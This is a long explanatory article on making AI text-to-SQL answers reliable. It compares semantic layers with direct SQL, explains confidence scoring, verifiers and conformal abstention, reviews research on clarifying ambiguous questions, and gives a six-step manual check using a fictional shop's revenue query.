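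Cube, another vendor, ran a test closer to that problem. Its *semantic-layer-benchmark* contains 100 questions about a fictional retailer. Three models answered them once with the schema alone and once with a few added pages of notes on metric formulas, default tables and known traps. The notes raised accuracy from 46–51% to about 68%. Cube sells a semantic layer, but the models in this test wrote all the SQL themselves, so the gain of 17 to 23 points came from the notes alone. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the three models tested, so the exact figures are a little doubtful.

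Cube's *Why semantic layers make LLM analytics reliable* concludes that a stronger model would not close the gap. The three models scored about the same, but that is weak evidence about later models. Omni, which sells analytics software with its own semantic layer, credits its lead in an in-house test more to the agent software around the layer than to the layer alone.

### Wrong numbers from a semantic layer

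Ganz and Perigaud write that a semantic layer query is correct if the model picks the right metric and dimensions. That is much easier to defend than their claim, in the same post, that the semantic layer "never silently returns wrong data". If someone asks the shop for September revenue, meaning revenue after refunds, the model may pick `revenue` instead of `net_revenue` and return 300 with no error message.

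The benchmark's own definitions contain similar pairs. According to the documentation for SLayer, another semantic layer that can import dbt's files, they include loss payments, loss reserves (money set aside for claims) and total loss, the sum of the two. A model that answers "How much have we lost on this claim?" with loss payments alone would return a figure that is correct for payments but too low for the total loss.

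The models still made mistakes with the layer. Sonnet was correct on 216 of 220 runs (98.2%), and Ganz and Perigaud don't say whether the other four ended in an error message or a wrong number. Each question was run 20 times, so all four failures were on questions that Sonnet answered correctly on other runs. Fixed rules for writing SQL don't make the whole system consistent, because a language model still makes the request.

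In dbt Labs' *Comparing models and thinking effort*, Claude Opus 4.6, the largest model tested, scored about 87% on the eight questions that the layer could answer, at all four of its effort settings. Each question ran five times per setting, so a model that always failed one of the eight would score 87.5%. Opus probably misread the same question every time, while Sonnet and the GPT models got it right nearly every time from the same definitions.

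The definition can also be wrong. In Snowflake's sample file, profit is the amount of a sale minus its cost, with "net income" as a synonym. Net income normally also subtracts wages, rent and tax, so a user who asked this system for net income would get a figure that is far too high. A real file could easily contain the same mistake, which would be harder to notice because everyone who asked would get the same figure.

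Joins inside the layer can also inflate totals, and a definition can go out of date there just as it can in a note.

Even so, the remaining errors are easier to check. A person who can't read SQL can read "revenue after refunds, 1 to 30 September" and see whether it is what they meant, whereas with direct SQL they would have to notice a missing filter or a doubled row. The layer removes most technical errors, such as the shop's 500, and leaves mainly errors of meaning. Business users are better placed to catch these if the system shows them the metric and dates it used.

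### The work of writing definitions

A semantic layer can answer only questions that its definitions cover. With the shop's file, a user could group revenue by status or date but not by city. Shi (2026), in *Semantic Layers Are a Patch. Ontologies Are the Fix*, argues that this limit is permanent because people think of new questions faster than a data team can write definitions. The amount of data open to AI would then grow only as fast as the team. Shi works for TextQL, which sells an agent that maps the data by itself, and he illustrates the claim with a sketch instead of measurements. The zero in dbt Labs' table supports part of his argument, although adding three tables removed it.

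Vendors don't publish how much labour metric definitions take, so it is hard to estimate. If each definition took about 30 minutes, as each of Kensho's reviewed reference queries did, 100 metrics would take 50 hours. Getting finance and sales to agree on what each metric means would probably take longer than writing the definitions.

Anthropic used a language model to generate metric definitions from raw tables and logs of old queries. Its agent did worse on tests with these definitions than with a smaller set that people had curated, though Anthropic doesn't say how much worse. The generated definitions looked plausible but contained the ambiguities that the team wanted to remove.

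For example, the shop's query log might contain one revenue query with the status filter, one without it, one that subtracts refunds and one that reads `orders_sept`. A model that summarised the log could produce the metrics `revenue`, `total_sales`, `net_sales` and `september_revenue`, each with a sensible description. The agent would again have to choose between 300, 360 and 250, all of which would now look official.

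Models wrote the extra tables in the dbt Labs test and the column descriptions in the Bodo.ai test, and both worked well. These results are compatible with Anthropic's because those models were working out how tables connect and what columns contain, which can usually be determined from the data. Whether the shop's finance team subtracts refunds can't be. The dbt Labs model also had a known set of questions to make answerable, while Anthropic's definitions had to serve questions that nobody had asked yet.

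It is reasonable to have the model draft descriptions and joins and a person decide the business rule. Anthropic recommends something similar, with Claude writing the documentation and a person owning each definition. It also advises keeping the number of definitions small and removing near-duplicate tables, so that a search for "revenue" returns one answer. Automatic checks should then reject changes that bypass the agreed definitions, to keep the duplicates from coming back.

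### When direct SQL makes more sense

Ganz and Perigaud recommend direct SQL for one-off analyses and small datasets, and the semantic layer for company-wide metrics, board papers and anything an auditor will see. dbt Labs would gain from recommending its layer for everything, so its advice to use direct SQL for some work is fairly credible.

Its benchmark supports the advice. On the three questions that the layer couldn't answer, GPT-5.3 Codex got every run right with direct SQL, and Sonnet got 70% of its runs right. A system that used the layer for the other eight questions and direct SQL for these three would have scored 100% with GPT and about 92% with Sonnet, without any added tables.

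That calculation assumes that the system always switches when it should. An error from the layer is a clear signal to switch, but the model may never trigger one. If someone asks the shop for profit, the model could notice that no such metric exists, or it could settle for `net_revenue` because its name is closest. Switching also removes the layer's protection where it may matter most. dbt Labs' *Historical Comparison (2023 vs 2026)* points out that a model writing direct SQL has no built-in way to recognize that certain joins are problematic, so it attempts every question.

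Data teams often can't define metrics for exploratory questions in advance. For example, no team would have had a metric ready for the least predictable taxi routes in OpenAI's demonstration. An analyst exploring data also looks at each result before deciding what to ask next, so they have a good chance of noticing a mistake, and a rough figure may be enough to show whether an idea is worth pursuing.

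Anthropic combines the two approaches. Its agent has to try the semantic layer first. If the layer doesn't cover a question, the agent reads the team's written guidance, about 30 files for that business area, and writes its own SQL. Such a system can be useful before the semantic layer covers everything, and the questions the layer repeatedly fails to cover show which definitions to write next.

Exploratory figures need more care when they are used outside the conversation. If an analyst gets a September revenue figure of 360 from direct SQL and wants to put it in a board paper, running the same question through the agreed definition would return 300 and expose the missing filter. If no definition exists yet, someone has to check the SQL before anyone else relies on the number.

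## Deciding automatically when to answer, ask or refuse

A score of 95% on a private test means about one answer in twenty is wrong, but it doesn't show which ones. If an analyst had to check the SQL behind every answer, the system would save little work. Instead, the system can estimate how likely each query is to be right and hold back the doubtful ones. If the query looks faulty, the system can refuse or pass the question to an analyst. If the question has more than one reading, it can ask the user which one they meant.

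### Measuring a confidence score

Suppose the shop's system gives each of its queries a confidence score from 0 to 1:

| Question | System's answer | Right? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many orders did customers cancel? | 1 | Yes | 0.9 |
| How much has the shop refunded? | 50 | Yes | 0.8 |
| What was revenue in September? | 360 | No | 0.7 |
| What was revenue in October? | 150 | Yes | 0.4 |
| What was September revenue after refunds? | 350 | No | 0.3 |

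A useful score ranks right queries above wrong ones. AUROC, the standard measure of this, is the chance that a right query scores higher than a wrong one:

AUROC = Pr(score of a random right query > score of a random wrong query)

The AUROC is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong query in which the right query has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Here three right and two wrong queries make six pairs, and the right query scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

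To use the score, the shop picks a threshold and shows only the answers that reach it. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = questions answered / questions asked

selective risk = wrong answers / questions answered

With a threshold of 0.6, the system answers three of the five questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 60% and selective risk is 33%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 reduces coverage to 40% and selective risk to zero. At both thresholds, the system withholds its correct answer about October.

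A score is calibrated if it works as a probability, so that about 80% of the queries that score 0.8 are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n queries into groups with similar scores and averages the gap:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in group b − average score in group b|

Here n_b is the number of queries in group b. Calibration is separate from ranking. Halving every score would leave the AUROC unchanged but make the scores far too low as probabilities.

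Calibration matters because it lets the shop choose its threshold from the cost of a mistake. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs c. If a query is right with probability p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, which is positive when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the system should answer whenever the probability that its answer is correct is above 50%. If a wrong answer does 19 times as much harm, that probability has to be above 95%.

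### Which signals predict a right answer

Dave and colleagues describe several confidence scores that come from the system's own behaviour, including agreement among repeated queries, the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, and checks that run the query. A verifier provides a separate judgement, in which a model reads the question and the generated query and decides whether the query answers the question.

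Richardson (2026), in *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?*, compared these signals on 800 BIRD questions about eight databases. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, wrote eight queries for each question. Richardson took the most common one and counted it as right if its result matched the reference query's. By that standard 45.1% were right. The table shows how well each signal separated right queries from wrong ones:

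| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The query runs and returns rows | 0.500 |
| The tables and columns used resemble the question | 0.553 |
| Repeated queries return the same result | 0.613 |
| Repeated queries have the same structure | 0.619 |
| The model's own probability for its query | 0.669 |
| Repeated queries are identical | 0.675 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o-mini | 0.724 |
| Verifier: GPT-4o | 0.770 |
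| Verifier: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.776 |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined | 0.822 |

Successful execution was no better than chance at identifying correct queries, because wrong queries usually run too. Agreement between queries was only a little better, because a model can make the same mistake every time. If it leaves out the shop's status filter in all eight queries, it gets 360 eight times, and the wrong answer has full agreement. These repeated mistakes were most common on simple questions, where agreement had an AUROC of 0.638 and a verifier had 0.755.

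The model's own probability might work better if it were calculated more carefully. Richardson averaged it over the whole query, including words such as `SELECT` that carry little information. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it helps to account for the structure of SQL and focus on the parts of the query that refer to the schema.

Verifiers probably do better because most of the errors were in the calculation, which a verifier can compare with the question. GPT-4o-mini got only 27.7% of the questions that needed arithmetic, such as a ratio or percentage, right. The number of joins hardly mattered, as it got 48% right with no joins and 45% with three or more. The GPT-4o verifier was especially good at judging arithmetic (0.813), but it did worse than agreement on the 69 questions that used `GROUP BY`.

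The pair of verifiers did best because the two models made different mistakes. The correlation between their scores was only 0.43. Each model's raw probabilities were badly calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.319 for GPT-4o and 0.210 for Claude. A simple statistical model that combined the two reduced this error to 0.031 on questions it had not been fitted to.

Asking a model to judge its own work is much less reliable. When Richardson had GPT-4o-mini review and revise its queries, accuracy rose only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet the model reported at least 90% confidence in 99% of the revised queries. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) cites an earlier study in which rescaling a model's word probabilities predicted errors better than prompting the model to check itself.

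A verifier's performance also depends on the information it is given. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.692 as a verifier when given only the question and the SQL. Adding the schema made no real difference (0.688), but adding BIRD's background notes raised the score to 0.724.

### What happens to 1,000 questions

To test refusals, Richardson chose thresholds on half of the questions and measured the results on the other half. With a target of at most 30% wrong answers, the system using the combined signals answered 27% of the questions and got 24% of those wrong. No threshold on agreement among repeated queries met the target.

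For 1,000 questions at the generator's average accuracy of 45.1%, this works out roughly as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 205 | 65 | 270 |
| Held back | 246 | 484 | 730 |
| All questions | 451 | 549 | 1,000 |

The system shows users 65 wrong answers instead of 549, but it also withholds more right answers than it gives. Nearly a quarter of the answers users see are still wrong. Under the scoring rule above, this policy is better than answering everything if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the value of a right one. If the penalty is more than about three times that value, refusing every question would be better, which rules out most uses in finance. A stricter target of 20% reduced the share of wrong answers to 14%, but the system then answered only 9% of questions.

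Much of this is due to the weak generator. Suppose a current system gets 90% of its queries right, and the verifiers still pass 45% of right queries and 12% of wrong ones. The system would give 405 right answers and 12 wrong ones per 1,000 questions, a selective risk of about 3%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because a better model makes subtler mistakes. When Richardson switched the generator to the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, the AUROC of the GPT-4o-mini verifier fell from 0.724 to 0.677. Richardson recommends using a verifier at least as strong as the model that writes the SQL.

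A second problem is that BIRD's reference queries contain many errors, so some of the 65 "wrong" answers may be right and some of the 205 "right" ones may be wrong. A verifier is also marked wrong when it correctly rejects a query that repeats the annotator's mistake. The ranking of the signals is probably reliable, since verifiers also beat agreement on Spider (0.712 for GPT-4o against 0.618), but the true figure could be higher or lower than 24%.

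### Training a verifier

Calling a large model to check every answer costs money, so Richardson also trained smaller verifiers on 6,400 queries labelled right or wrong. On databases they had seen in training, they scored 0.77 to 0.80, about as good as GPT-4o. On new databases they scored only 0.66 to 0.67, no better than checking whether repeated queries agreed. GPT-4o, with no special training, averaged 0.710 on the same new databases. Training on more databases, using a larger model and teaching the verifier a stronger model's reasoning all failed to close the gap.

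A small trained classifier may be enough for an organisation that only needs a verifier for its own warehouse. With a target of 20% wrong answers, one such classifier answered 21% of the questions on familiar databases, against 9% for GPT-4o, and needed no extra call to a language model. But it would probably need retraining as the tables and definitions change, just as Anthropic's notes needed constant updates.

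A verifier can also choose among several queries instead of deciding whether to answer. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*, trained models for this job. An outcome reward model scores a finished answer without judging the steps that led to it. The training had three stages:

1. A text-to-SQL model wrote 32 candidate queries for each training question.
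2. A program ran every candidate, labelled it "Yes" if its result matched the reference query's and "No" if it didn't, and threw away candidates that failed to run.
3. A language model learned to predict the label from the schema, the question and the query. Its probability for "Yes" then served as the score.

On BIRD's 1,534 development questions, the first query from a small generator was right 63.9% of the time. Choosing the most common result among 32 candidates raised this to 67.0%, and choosing the candidate that a reward model scored highest raised it to 68.9%. At least one of the 32 candidates was right for 80.6% of the questions, so the reward model chose a wrong query for about 180 questions that had a right one.

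Generating more candidate queries helped little. Going from 8 to 32 candidates raised the share of questions with at least one correct candidate by more than four points, but accuracy with the reward model rose by only 0.4 points. A reward model about four times as large did slightly worse. Picking out the correct query seems to be harder than generating it.

These gains came on new databases, since BIRD uses different databases for training and development. This seems to conflict with Richardson's result, but ranking several queries for one question may be easier than deciding which of many unrelated questions the system got right. Tritto and colleagues also trained on far more examples. Their method always returns a query, so nearly a third of its answers are wrong. A threshold on the score could hold some of these back, but Tritto and colleagues tested the score only for choosing among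 candidates.

### A statistical guarantee and its assumptions

A threshold that worked on past questions may not work on new ones. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that gives a guarantee about new cases under certain assumptions. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied it in *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* to the step in which a model lists the tables and columns a query needs.

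The model writes its list of relevant tables and columns one token at a time. At each token, small classifiers read the model's internal state and estimate whether the list is about to go wrong. Chen and colleagues used the internal state because their model's probabilities were close to 1 whether it was right or wrong. When the classifiers predict an error, the system stops and either refuses or asks a person whether the table or column is relevant.

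The guarantee comes from a set of past examples for which the correct label ("error" or "no error") is known. Suppose there are 99 of them and the shop accepts a 10% error rate:

1. For each example, compute 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high value means the classifier did badly.
2. Sort the 99 values and use the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new token, keep every label whose value is no higher than the threshold.

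If the new token comes from the same kind of data as the old examples, its value is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among them. The chance that the correct label is kept is therefore at least 90%. In general, for an accepted error rate α,

Pr(the correct label is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

Chen and colleagues combine classifiers from five layers of the model, which weakens the guarantee to 1 − 2α, or 80% here.

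In practice it did better than that. Without refusals, the model found exactly the right tables for 79.7% of BIRD questions. When it could refuse, it answered 68.1% of the questions and found exactly the right tables for 98.9% of those. It refused 12.8% of all questions unnecessarily.

The guarantee assumes that old and new questions are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. If the shop's finance team changes its definition of revenue on 1 September, the examples from August are no longer exchangeable with new questions. Chen and colleagues mention a weaker version for data that isn't exchangeable, but they don't test performance on changing data. The main guarantee also holds only on average across questions, so a system could meet it and still do badly on finance questions.

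A more basic limit is that the guarantee covers only tables and columns. The shop's wrong total of 350 came from the right tables and columns, so this check would not catch it. When a person helped the system choose, it found exactly the right tables and columns for 96% to 97% of BIRD questions. A small model that wrote queries from those choices was still right only 64.7% of the time, slightly below the 66.2% it reached when given the correct tables and columns for every question.

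The system turned to a person on about a third of the BIRD questions, but in over 40% of those cases it would have been right without help. In a small user study, people with no SQL experience answered most of its questions correctly, but their accuracy fell to 89% on columns in the hardest questions. The method needs access to the model's internal state, so it doesn't work with models that companies can use only through a provider's service.

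Richardson tried to guarantee a maximum error rate for the answers themselves. This worked only with a target of 40% wrong answers, where the system answered 16% of questions and got 22% of those wrong. Any such guarantee depends on the labels used to set it up. The main claim of *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) is that the labels produced by running the queries determine the risk the method reports. If the reference queries are wrong, the guarantee only limits how often the system disagrees with wrong answers.

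### Adversarial review at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a separate reviewing agent to improve answers before users see them. The reviewer challenges every assumption behind a proposed answer. If it finds a serious problem, the main agent must fix the query and resubmit it for review. The instructions forbid the main agent from approving its own work.

On Anthropic's own test questions, the review raised accuracy by 6%, used 32% more tokens and took 72% longer. If the 6% means percentage points, reviewing 1,000 answers would give 60 more right answers and use as many extra tokens as answering 320 more questions without review. That is a little over five questions' worth of tokens for each extra right answer, which is worthwhile for a board paper but probably not for a casual question in Slack.

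When the team switched to a cheaper reviewer to save time, it lost most of the accuracy gain and the system was barely faster. This fits Richardson's finding that the verifier should be at least as strong as the generator. The gain with the original reviewer was much larger than the 1.7 points that GPT-4o-mini got from reviewing its own queries, perhaps because Anthropic's reviewer is a stronger model with access to the company's notes. These results come from Anthropic's tests of its own models on its own questions.

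### Finding questions with more than one reading

A verifier has limited use when the question is unclear. For "What was revenue in September?", the queries that return 300 and 250 are both good SQL, so a high score for either one doesn't show what the user meant.

*Two Surfaces of Ambiguity* (Liu and Erdelt, 2026) compares two ways to detect ambiguous questions. In the first, a model reads the question and schema and lists everything unclear. In the second, the model writes ten different queries for the question and then lists the points on which they differ. The test used the 300 tasks in the smaller version of BIRD-Interact, which have 1,550 labelled ambiguities.

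Reading the question and comparing queries found similar shares of the ambiguities overall, about 47% to 66% depending on the model, but they tended to find different kinds. Reading the question found 85% to 92% of the cases where the user's intention was vague, such as an undefined "top" or a word that could mean two columns. Comparing queries was better at finding choices that arise only when writing the SQL. For one model, it found 86% of the ambiguities about joins, while reading the question found 38%. Using both methods took three model calls and found 61% to 72% of all ambiguities.

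Neither method reliably detected when the rounding of a number was unspecified. The ten queries often rounded differently, but the model rarely flagged this, perhaps because it treated rounding as unimportant.

Finding more ambiguities doesn't always help the person who has to answer the questions. The combined method produced about ten questions per task, even after duplicates were removed. One was whether to use a `LEFT JOIN` or an `INNER JOIN`, which most business users could not answer. In the shop, a better question would be "Should orders without a refund be included?" When Liu and Erdelt gave agents the questions as hints, their scores rose by about 2 to 7 points. However, hints from reading the question alone helped just as much as the combined list.

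### What tests of clarification found

BIRD-Interact can test whether an agent asks the right questions. Huo et al. took clear tasks and made them ambiguous by replacing precise wording with vague phrases such as "elderly people" and removing entries from the knowledge base that the agent reads. Each ambiguity comes with the piece of SQL that resolves it, which a simulated user relies on to answer the agent's questions. Annotators checked that each task could be solved only with the clarifications.

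A language model simulating the user tends to give away the answer. Ordinary simulators responded inappropriately to up to 67.4% of the questions they should have refused. Huo et al. reduced this to as little as 2.7% by having the model first classify each question as one it may or may not answer. Agents' success rates with this simulator correlated fairly well with their success rates with real people (0.84 across seven models).

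GPT-5 scored low on BIRD-Interact partly because it asked poor clarifying questions. When Huo et al. gave it the clarification conversations of two other models, Qwen-3-Coder and o3-mini, its success rate at writing SQL improved significantly.

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested a much newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 171 of the BIRD-Interact tasks. The study included only tasks that the agent could solve when it had all the clarifications, so any failure came from missing information. The agent solved 22.8% of them when it had to answer in a single turn and 74.3% when it could explore the database and ask the user.

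The agent still stopped asking too early. The tasks had 3.6 ambiguities on average, and it asked about 2.6. In 40.4% of tasks, it got the right result without asking about every ambiguity, so more than half of its successes depended partly on a guess. In another 17.0%, it didn't ask about every ambiguity and got the wrong result.

Li and colleagues then told the agent how many questions to ask. Accuracy was 64.9% with two questions and 88.9% with ten. When told to ask ten, the agent asked nine or ten, but about three were about unimportant points and nearly two had no answer, so few real users would tolerate this.

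Telling the agent to plan its questions first helped somewhat, but it planned 4.1 questions per task and asked only 3.3, because it became confident after a few answers and dropped the rest. The researchers therefore stored the planned questions in a list outside the model and blocked the final query until the agent had asked or deliberately removed each one. Accuracy rose to 81.3% with 4.2 questions per task, and wrong answers with something left unasked fell from 17.0% to 8.2%. On a second set of BIRD-Interact tasks, the list also halved these failures but left accuracy unchanged at 67.1%.

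These tests probably exaggerate how often an agent needs to ask, because the researchers made the tasks vague on purpose. The simulated user is also always available and knows exactly what it wants, whereas a real user who asks for revenue may not have thought about refunds.

### Asking the user or assuming a default

Asking has a cost as well, since it interrupts the user and delays the answer. Let p be the probability that the likeliest reading is the one the user meant, L the cost of answering the wrong question, and a the cost of asking. Asking is worthwhile when

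(1 − p) × L > a

Suppose 80% of the shop's staff mean revenue before refunds, and a clarifying question takes half a minute to answer. If the figure is for a board paper and a mistake would take 30 minutes to correct, guessing wastes 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes on average, so the system should ask. If someone wants a rough idea and would notice a wrong guess and rephrase within a minute, guessing wastes about 12 seconds on average, so the system should use the default.

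A system can also skip a clarifying question when both readings give the same result. In October both give 150, provided the shop subtracts refunds from the month of the original order, but in September they give 300 and 250. Liu and Erdelt suggest showing users the competing results when they differ, but did not test this. People may find it easier to choose between "300 before refunds" and "250 after refunds" than to answer an abstract question about definitions.

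According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI's in-house agent asks for clarification when instructions are unclear, but if the user doesn't reply, it picks a sensible default and carries on. If a question about business growth gives no dates, for example, it may assume the last seven or 30 days. It lists its assumptions with the answer.

A default suits date ranges, because most readers will notice "last 30 days" and can ask again. It is riskier for choices that readers may not know are being made, such as whether to subtract refunds. If the model picks the default afresh each time, two users can also get different figures. OpenAI has published no data on how often users reply or how often the defaults are right.

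Anthropic leaves less to the model. The template for its agent's instructions lists ambiguous terms that the agent must always clarify. It fixes other choices in advance, so that "last month" always means the last complete calendar month. It also names subjects the agent should not answer questions about, such as product and pricing recommendations, and the team it should refer the user to.

For the shop, the equivalent rules would be to ask about refunds whenever the answer depends on them, always use UTC dates and say so, and refuse to calculate profit because the database doesn't record costs. These rules take some work to write, but they don't depend on the agent noticing that a question is ambiguous. Li and colleagues found that even when the agent does notice, it often fails to follow up.

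## Checking an answer by hand

Automatic verifiers and clarifying questions let some wrong answers through, so a person has to check the figures that matter. Suppose someone asks the shop's system for September revenue after refunds. It returns 350, from this query:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.amount - r.amount) AS net_revenue
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.status = 'paid'
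  AND o.ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND o.ordered_at <  '2026-10-01';
```

The query runs without error, and 350 is a believable figure. A full check has six steps and might take ten minutes for a query this simple.

### The six steps

First, before reading the SQL, the checker restates the question in one sentence: "the total of paid orders placed from 1 to 30 September, less all refunds on those orders so far". To write this, the checker must decide whether to count the refund of 5 October, which determines whether the answer is 250 or 280. Someone who reads the SQL first may accept the model's choice.

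Next, the checker confirms the source tables and the metric definition. This query reads the live `orders` and `refunds` tables, not the old copy `orders_sept`. The checker also needs to know whether finance's current definition of revenue after refunds matches the restated question, and when finance last changed that definition.

The third step is to check the filters and dates against the restated question. Missing conditions are harder to notice than wrong ones, so it helps to take each part of the question and find the line of SQL that implements it. Date boundaries need particular care. The condition `ordered_at <= '2026-09-30'` looks right but excludes orders placed after midnight at the start of that day, so it would drop O2. The filters in the shop's query are correct.

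The fourth step tests the join by counting rows:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) AS row_count,
       COUNT(DISTINCT o.order_id) AS order_count
FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN refunds r ON r.order_id = o.order_id
WHERE o.status = 'paid'
  AND o.ordered_at >= '2026-09-01'
  AND o.ordered_at <  '2026-10-01';
```

Running this with the join, without it, and with a plain join gives:

| Version | Rows | Different orders |
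|---|---|---|
| No join | 2 | 2 |
| `LEFT JOIN` (the shop's query) | 3 | 2 |
| Plain `JOIN` | 2 | 1 |

Three rows for two orders means the query counts an order twice. The last line shows why the checker needs both counts. A plain join drops O1 and doubles O2, so the row count is the same as without a join.

The fifth step is to compare the answer with a known total. If the finance dashboard shows 300 for September before refunds, revenue after refunds can't be 350. The shop's paid orders total 450, and October accounts for 150 of that, so a September figure of 360 before refunds can't be right. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch, because the dashboard may have the same error. If it also read `orders_sept`, both figures would be 360.

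Finally, the checker recomputes a small slice by hand. On 28 September the shop had one order, O1, for 100 with no refund, so revenue after refunds was 100, but the query returns null. On 30 September the correct figure is 200 − 20 − 30 = 150, but the query returns 350. The best slices contain awkward cases, such as an order with several refunds and one with none. If every order in the slice had exactly one refund, the faulty query would return the correct revenue.

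A manager who doesn't know SQL can do a good part of this:

| Step | What a manager can do | What needs SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the question | All of it | Nothing |
| Confirm the source and definition | Compare the names shown with the answer against finance's definition | Finding the tables, if the system shows only a query |
| Read the filters and dates | Check them, if the system lists them in words | Checking that the list matches the query |
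| Test the joins | Very little | Counting rows and orders |
| Compare with a known total | All of it, if there is a trusted dashboard | Computing a total, if there isn't |
| Recompute a slice | Add up a few orders from the sales records | Running the same query on the slice |

If the manager does the last step by asking the system for revenue on 28 September alone, the system may write a different query, and a correct answer would then not show whether the first answer was right.

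### How people check in practice

Most people know that AI makes mistakes. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 US adults by Google and the Ad Council, reports that many compare AI output with other online sources. The shop's revenue isn't online, so its staff need to check answers against a dashboard or the original records.

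Professionals often check AI-generated code informally. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) reports a 2025 survey in which 527 researchers who write code described how they had checked a recent piece of it. Of these, 52.8% mentioned running the code, 3% automated tests and 2% review by another person. Running a query can't reveal a silent error. The researchers' confidence in their checking was unrelated to the checks they described.

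Data analysts do somewhat better. The 22 analysts in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023) began by asking what the AI had done, and moved on to the data when something looked wrong. A silent error may not look wrong, so it is worth comparing the result with a known total and computing a slice by hand even when the SQL reads well.

Checking also tends to come last, when time is short. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 16 people, from beginners to experts, to repair difficult queries that ran but gave wrong results. Participants had up to 20 minutes per query and spent a median of 5.5 minutes understanding it and 1.3 minutes verifying the repair. In 29% of attempts they never reached verification. Most of those who did traced the SQL clause by clause or looked over the output. Only three spot-checked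 individual rows, and two said that with more time they would have built a small test database.

Participants finished 74% of the tasks when they could use ChatGPT and 31% when they had only a search engine. Among the repairs they finished with ChatGPT, 72% were correct. GPT-5.4, one of the models behind the chatbot, repaired 90% to 100% of the same queries when the researchers ran it themselves. Part of the difference comes from what participants put in their prompts. More than half of the prompts that contained SQL included neither the task's requirements nor the database's schema. Some participants, mainly undergraduates, wanted a hint and not a solution, but someone who uses a second AI model to help check a figure should give it the restated question, the full query and the schema.

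### Whether people catch the errors

Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) make the closest comparison between AI-assisted and hand-written SQL in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*. They recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL and gave each the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints about which columns to use. Ten used a commercial text-to-SQL product, running on GPT-4o, that showed its SQL and let them edit it. The other ten wrote their own queries in Snowflake.

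| | With AI | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 418 seconds | 629 seconds |
| Correct answers | 46% | 64% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The AI users were 31% faster by the researchers' preferred estimate, which reduces the influence of a few very slow answers. Their accuracy was 18 points lower, but with ten people in each group the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The gap shrinks to 14 points without one session in which the product kept timing out. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a current one would probably write correct queries far more often.

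Of the AI users' 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten AI users submitted a query that also matched surnames such as Adams and returned 39 instead of the correct 21. The participants could read SQL, had the query on the screen, and looked at the schema on nearly every task, yet they accepted answers like this one.

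Satisfaction was a poor guide to accuracy. Among the 11 participants whose spoken comments the researchers could analyse, AI users were right on 57% of the tasks where they said something positive and 38% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. For people writing SQL by hand, the figures were 65% and 67%. Confusion was a better guide. AI users were right on 31% of the tasks where they sounded confused and 67% of the others. A checker who feels unsure about a query should probably stop and count some rows.

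The study doesn't measure how many of the model's errors people caught, because the researchers had no record of the SQL before users edited it. People who wrote their own queries also got 36% wrong. Participants received a fixed fee regardless of accuracy, so they had less reason to check than an analyst who needs the answer for work.

#### Tools that help people check

Better displays of the query don't reliably solve the problem. Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, gave 26 people only incorrect queries and asked them to find and repair the mistakes. Participants edited the SQL directly or used one of three aids: a step-by-step explanation in English, a diagram of the query, or a chatbot that asked questions. They repaired 53% to 60% of the queries with each method, and none of the aids made them significantly faster overall. They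 fixed 73% of the easy queries and 30% of the hard ones. Mistakes confined to one place, such as a wrong value in a filter, were easier to repair than faulty joins.

*SQLucid* (2024) reports much better results from a different design. The tool translates each part of a query into an English step, such as "Keep the records where month is January". A user can click on a step to see the data it produces, and can correct the query by rewriting the step. Thirty university students used SQLucid and two rival tools, with ten minutes and eight questions for each tool. Of the answers they accepted as finished, 85% were correct with SQLucid, against 67% and 56% with the rivals.

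These two studies conflict less than they seem to, because both found the step-by-step explanation and the chatbot weak. The second study compared SQLucid with versions of those two aids. SQLucid's improvement may come from letting people see and edit each step in the same place. But its developers ran the test, and they used the small Spider databases and clearly worded questions. SQLucid's model was right on the first try only about half the time, and a current model's mistakes would probably be harder to spot.

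SQLucid uses fixed rules to generate its step-by-step English explanation directly from the SQL. This is worth copying because a language model could describe a status filter that the query doesn't contain.

#### People who don't know SQL

Half of the students in the SQLucid study had never used SQL. They got 5.4 of the 8 questions right on average, compared with 5.9 for the SQL experts, so a good display can apparently replace much of the skill of reading code. The study's tasks stated exactly what to find, but a sales manager at the shop would have to know that revenue excludes cancelled orders, a company rule that the display can't supply.

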